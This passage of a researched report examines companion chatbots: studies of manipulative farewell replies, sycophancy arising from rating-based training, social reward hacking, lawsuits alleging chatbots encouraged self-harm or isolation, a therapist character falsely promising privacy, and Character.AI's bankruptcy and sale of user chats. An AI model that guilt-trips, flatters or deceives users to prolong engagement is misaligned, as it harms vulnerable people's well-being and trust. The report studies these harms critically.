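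All five manipulative replies prolonged the chat. The abstract reports an increase of "up to 14×", but the multiple is so large because people who got the neutral reply sent almost nothing. Even the most effective reply extended the chat by only about 82 seconds. In about three quarters of the 250 prolonged chats the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving. People stayed out of curiosity or because they were annoyed enough to answer back; enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed.

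Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that such replies keep people in the conversation longer, but much weaker evidence about dependence. In a follow-up experiment, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require attachment to the chatbot. No participants returned the next day, so the experiments don't show what happens over ten months of use.

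De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing when a chatbot manipulates them through curiosity. Another of his team's experiments partly supports this. People who read the "one more thing" reply were no more inclined to abandon the app than people who read a neutral one, whereas begging and grabbing made people more inclined to abandon it. When asked directly, however, readers rated the curiosity hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply. In the summary of a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reported that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative intent. Teaching users to recognize the tactic might therefore help.

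The study doesn't show where the replies came from. They could have come from training, developers' instructions, or something the models picked up incidentally. Two facts give slight reasons to doubt that companies had tuned the farewells to keep people chatting. Chai, which had published a method for selecting the most engaging replies, had the lowest rate of the five, though it may have changed its system since 2023. The two most common tactics in the apps were also the least effective in the experiment.

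Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its score of zero shows that a companion chatbot can let users end a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues think this suggests that a designer's intentions matter, which is plausible. But Flourish differs from Character.AI in many ways, including its business model and its single supportive persona, and one app isn't enough to tell which difference is responsible. A Character.AI spokesperson told WIRED for its article *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye* that the company hadn't reviewed the study.

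### Evidence that chatbots ease loneliness

The farewell study grew out of earlier research in which De Freitas and other colleagues had concluded that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. That research included a study in which 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, also mention evidence of short-term relief from loneliness, alongside reports of dependence and self-harm. Many users report similar effects. In the first Character.AI survey, people credited chatbots with better moods and less loneliness, while other users complained of dependence and withdrawal from other people.

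However, Zhang and colleagues cite several studies, including one by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, that link companion chatbots to greater loneliness or less contact with people.

Both sets of findings could be right, since a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without improving someone's life over a year. The week-long study also limited people to 15 minutes a day with a chatbot the researchers had supplied, so it could not capture long sessions with a character someone had become attached to. It is good evidence about modest use over a short period, but critics worry about heavy use over many months. Zhang and colleagues suggest randomly assigning people to use chatbots either for companionship or for something else. If such an experiment ran long enough, it could show whether companionship use makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek it out.

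## Whether character chatbots pose a distinct risk, late 2025 to December 2026

Most of this research covered Character.AI and other companion apps, so it can't show whether a character is more dangerous than an ordinary assistant that somebody confides in. People who think it is usually have some mix of four claims in mind:

- Users arrive already attached to the fictional figure behind a character.
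- Characters stay in role when a user is in distress.
- The business depends on the time people spend.
- Many of the users are young.

If youth is the main problem, an age limit would greatly reduce the risk, but if role-play is the problem, adults need protection too.

### Attachments that users bring with them

Bhat (2025) argues for the first claim in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*. While Replika users start with a stranger, Character.AI users can talk to a hero they have loved for years, so a parasocial attachment that used to be one-way now seems mutual.

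This is plausible, but some of Bhat's own evidence weighs against it. When she searched the site for "girlfriend" and "boyfriend", the popular results were stock types, such as a rude ex who secretly wants you back and a "Murderer Boyfriend". Each had millions of interactions, and none relied on a figure the user already knew. Charlotte, the character Blaked fell for, began as a one-line prompt.

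Bhat also surveyed 344 users in January 2025. She found signs of compulsive use in 77.0% of responses, blurred boundaries or coercive scenarios in 74.4%, and a feeling of growing together with the character in 84.5%. One person had deleted the app three times and kept reinstalling it. Another felt guilty about leaving, as if abandoning someone. A participant's screenshot showed the site warning people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

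The percentages are weak evidence about users in general. Bhat recruited on two Reddit forums, one of them for people recovering from Character.AI, and coded the answers alone. One theme, at 63.7%, combines people who used characters to practice opening up with people who had stopped talking to anyone else. She calls the results hypothesis-generating. She also didn't compare users of familiar characters with users of invented ones, which would be necessary to test for inherited attachment.

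People in fan culture reply that people have always played with characters and know what they are doing. Fans write stories about characters created by others, dress up as them and act out scenes online. Bhat cites research finding that this helps people try out identities, especially young LGBTQ people without support at home. Some of her respondents described similar benefits. One felt comfortable being queer only around a character, and another said the chats "kept me from hurting myself some nights".

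Bhat accepts that role-play can help but argues that fan communities and gaming groups have norms and other human players. Somebody at the table can notice that a player is upset and stop the game, while a character will usually carry on for as long as the user does. This seems to be more than a case for moderation, because Blaked knew exactly what he was doing and became attached anyway. The presence of other people may protect players more than knowing that the game is fiction.

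### Social reward hacking

AI-safety researchers have a version of the argument that doesn't depend on chatbots playing characters. *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that months of conversation with a chatbot can change what users want, which is a problem for the usual idea of alignment, that an AI system should do what its users want. Suppose a man begins by wanting help with his shyness and ends up preferring the chatbot to company. The chatbot would pass a test of whether he is satisfied, because the relationship has changed what satisfies him.

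Socioaffective alignment means judging a system by how it behaves in its developing relationship with a user, including how it affects the user's preferences. Kirk and colleagues point to tensions between comfort now and well-being later, between influence and autonomy, and between the chatbot's company and other people's.

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on its training measure without doing what its designers intended. In social reward hacking, the model does this through social cues, such as flattery or expressions of need. These might bring longer chats, more self-disclosure or better ratings while harming the user's long-term well-being. For example, Chai's simplest reward model would have scored jealous replies higher if they tended to keep people typing.

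The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. It also weakens the case that character chatbots pose a distinct risk, because any chatbot trained on people's reactions could behave this way.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The main counterexample is ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Their complaint alleges that it became his closest confidant and advised him against opening up to his mother. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used it.

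Seven more suits followed that November. Four were over deaths by suicide, and six concerned adults. The two legal groups that brought them had also represented Megan Garcia, and the new allegations have the same problems of selection and causation as the earlier ones. But if even some of them are accurate, a chatbot can become dangerously important to an adult even when it plays no fictional character and the user has no prior attachment to one.

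Characters are therefore not the only chatbots that pose this risk, though they could still pose more of it per user. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. Character.AI could have a far higher rate and still account for fewer cases. Character.AI's surveys used different definitions, so the rates can't be compared.

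### Persona, agreeableness or long conversations

In April 2025, a few months before the Raines sued, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users in its trials had liked the new version.

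Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained in *GPT-4o Is an Absurd Sycophant* (2025) that the model gave people the answers they seemed to want. OpenAI's use of ratings produced this behavior, even though the model had no romantic role. Chai had found that using ratings could also lengthen conversations.

Experiments suggest that agreeableness alone can make a chatbot more appealing while harming the user's relationships. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then had 1,604 people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the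 model more and were more willing to use it again. These effects do not by themselves amount to emotional dependence.

A chatbot's persona is hard to separate from its agreeableness, because a friendly manner can itself make it agree more. *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that training five models to sound warmer led them to make more factual errors and go along with users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. A character written as a devoted girlfriend may therefore be more sycophantic than a plain assistant running on the same model.

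The length of a conversation also seems to matter. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. The admission deserves some weight because it concerns a fault in the company's own product. A tester who mentions suicide in a new chat may get a good response that someone three months into a relationship with a chatbot would not.

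On this evidence, a chatbot's agreeableness and long private conversations can cause much of the harm even without a character. A persona probably increases both, since it leads the model to produce more affectionate replies and gives the user a reason to return. Settling this would take a long randomized experiment that gave people either a character or a plain assistant running on the same model.

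### The end of open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, ahead of a full ban on November 25, according to the investment research firm Sacra. The chief executive later said in a court declaration that the process took several months. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling the steps "more conservative than our peers".

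The ban was a reasonable response to the evidence that minors are less able to protect themselves, but it did not protect adults, who kept access to the same characters.

Cutting off access also carried a risk, since Garcia had come to think that losing access to a character was central to her son's death. Tapering was presumably meant to soften the loss. The Wall Street Journal reported that teenagers said tearful goodbyes to their characters. Adults in China reacted similarly after the government banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" in July 2026. Some described an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

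Grief shows that people were attached, but not that the attachment harmed them. Judging harm requires knowing how they were doing six months later, and no published study appears to have followed the teenagers who lost access. Researchers could have used the ban to compare users who were 17 when it took effect with users who had just turned 18, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. The main difficulty would have been teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another app.

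### Kentucky's allegations

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI bears on whether characters stay in role. In October 2026, a newly unredacted version of the lawsuit revealed alleged chats from 2025 in which characters encouraged users, some of them reportedly children, to starve or harm themselves. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that one character called a user a "whale".

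If the chats are genuine, they took place after the company announced the safeguards that followed Garcia's lawsuit. They also show a different failure from the ones alleged against ChatGPT, which mostly involve too much agreement and intimacy. Models don't usually insult people unprompted, but a model playing a school bully or a cruel boyfriend will. The user may even have chosen that character on purpose, but that does little to protect someone with an eating disorder. This kind of in-character hostility is the best candidate for a risk specific to character chatbots, though so far it has only been alleged.

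Oberoi tried to reproduce the behavior and couldn't. The safety measures the company had added since 2025 may have worked. But one reporter's short test can't rule out the same behavior in a long conversation with a different character.

Another test showed a less obvious problem with staying in role. When two consumer groups asked a therapist character about privacy, it answered, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the exchange from a court filing by state attorneys general. The reply suited the role, since a real therapist would say much the same, but it was false because the company stored the chats and would soon try to transfer them to a buyer.

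### Whether engagement paid

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that the platform would shut down if nobody made a suitable offer. It also linked to support resources, evidently expecting that the news would upset some users.

The court papers gave the first detailed look at Character.AI's finances. Active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the site, according to the chief executive's declaration (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). Shazeer had given about the same figure in 2023. The company had about 12 million monthly users. It took in $5.3 million in August 2026, or roughly 44 cents per user, and was losing $8–9 million a month.

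Computing was the largest cost. It fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, when it totaled $56.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

These figures complicate the claim that the business depended on time spent. A subscriber pays the same for ten hours a month as for sixty, but PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that every conversation adds to the computing bill. Extra hours helped the business only if they led people to subscribe or stay subscribed, or impressed investors.

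The company introduced ads in mid-2025, and from then on a longer session could bring in more money. Monthly ad revenue rose from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. The company's incentive to keep people chatting therefore grew after Setzer's death. But ads covered only about a third of the computing bill, so longer sessions may have increased its losses.

Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, according to the filings, legal costs contributed to the company's failure but it was unsustainable even without them. Koebler argues that many AI companies have similar costs. Meta and Google can cover theirs with advertising revenue from other products, so they could afford to run companion chatbots for much longer. The bankruptcy doesn't show that dependence is bad for business, or that Character.AI never pursued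 engagement, since startups often lose money to grow and hope to profit later.

### Who gets the chats

Character.AI planned to sell its platform along with its most sensitive asset, the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data also included location-related metadata and risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of such data and that the proposed terms put no real limits on how a buyer could use it.

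They also pointed to the privacy policy, which had told users "we do not sell personal information", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The company answered that the same policy allowed it to transfer data in a sale of the business. On October 30 the judge declined to require an independent privacy ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

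The leading bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was incorporated the day before Character.AI selected it. The company tried to keep its backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge insisted on disclosure and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Its bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), up from an opening offer of $10 million. In a December 2 statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and histories, but that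 the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer.

That is a substantial concession, but it leaves two gaps. The states had objected to the sale of any chats that people wrote as minors, and someone who was 15 in spring 2023 is an adult now. The statement doesn't say what will happen to those early conversations. Jones raises the second gap, that the AI models are also for sale and the company may have trained them on data it had no right to use. Removing a teenager's account wouldn't remove what a model had learned from it. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models.

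The judge is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Adults attached to a character have reasons to worry about either outcome. If the transfer goes ahead, a buyer they never chose will hold their most private conversations. If the court blocks it, they could lose the character and everything they wrote with it.
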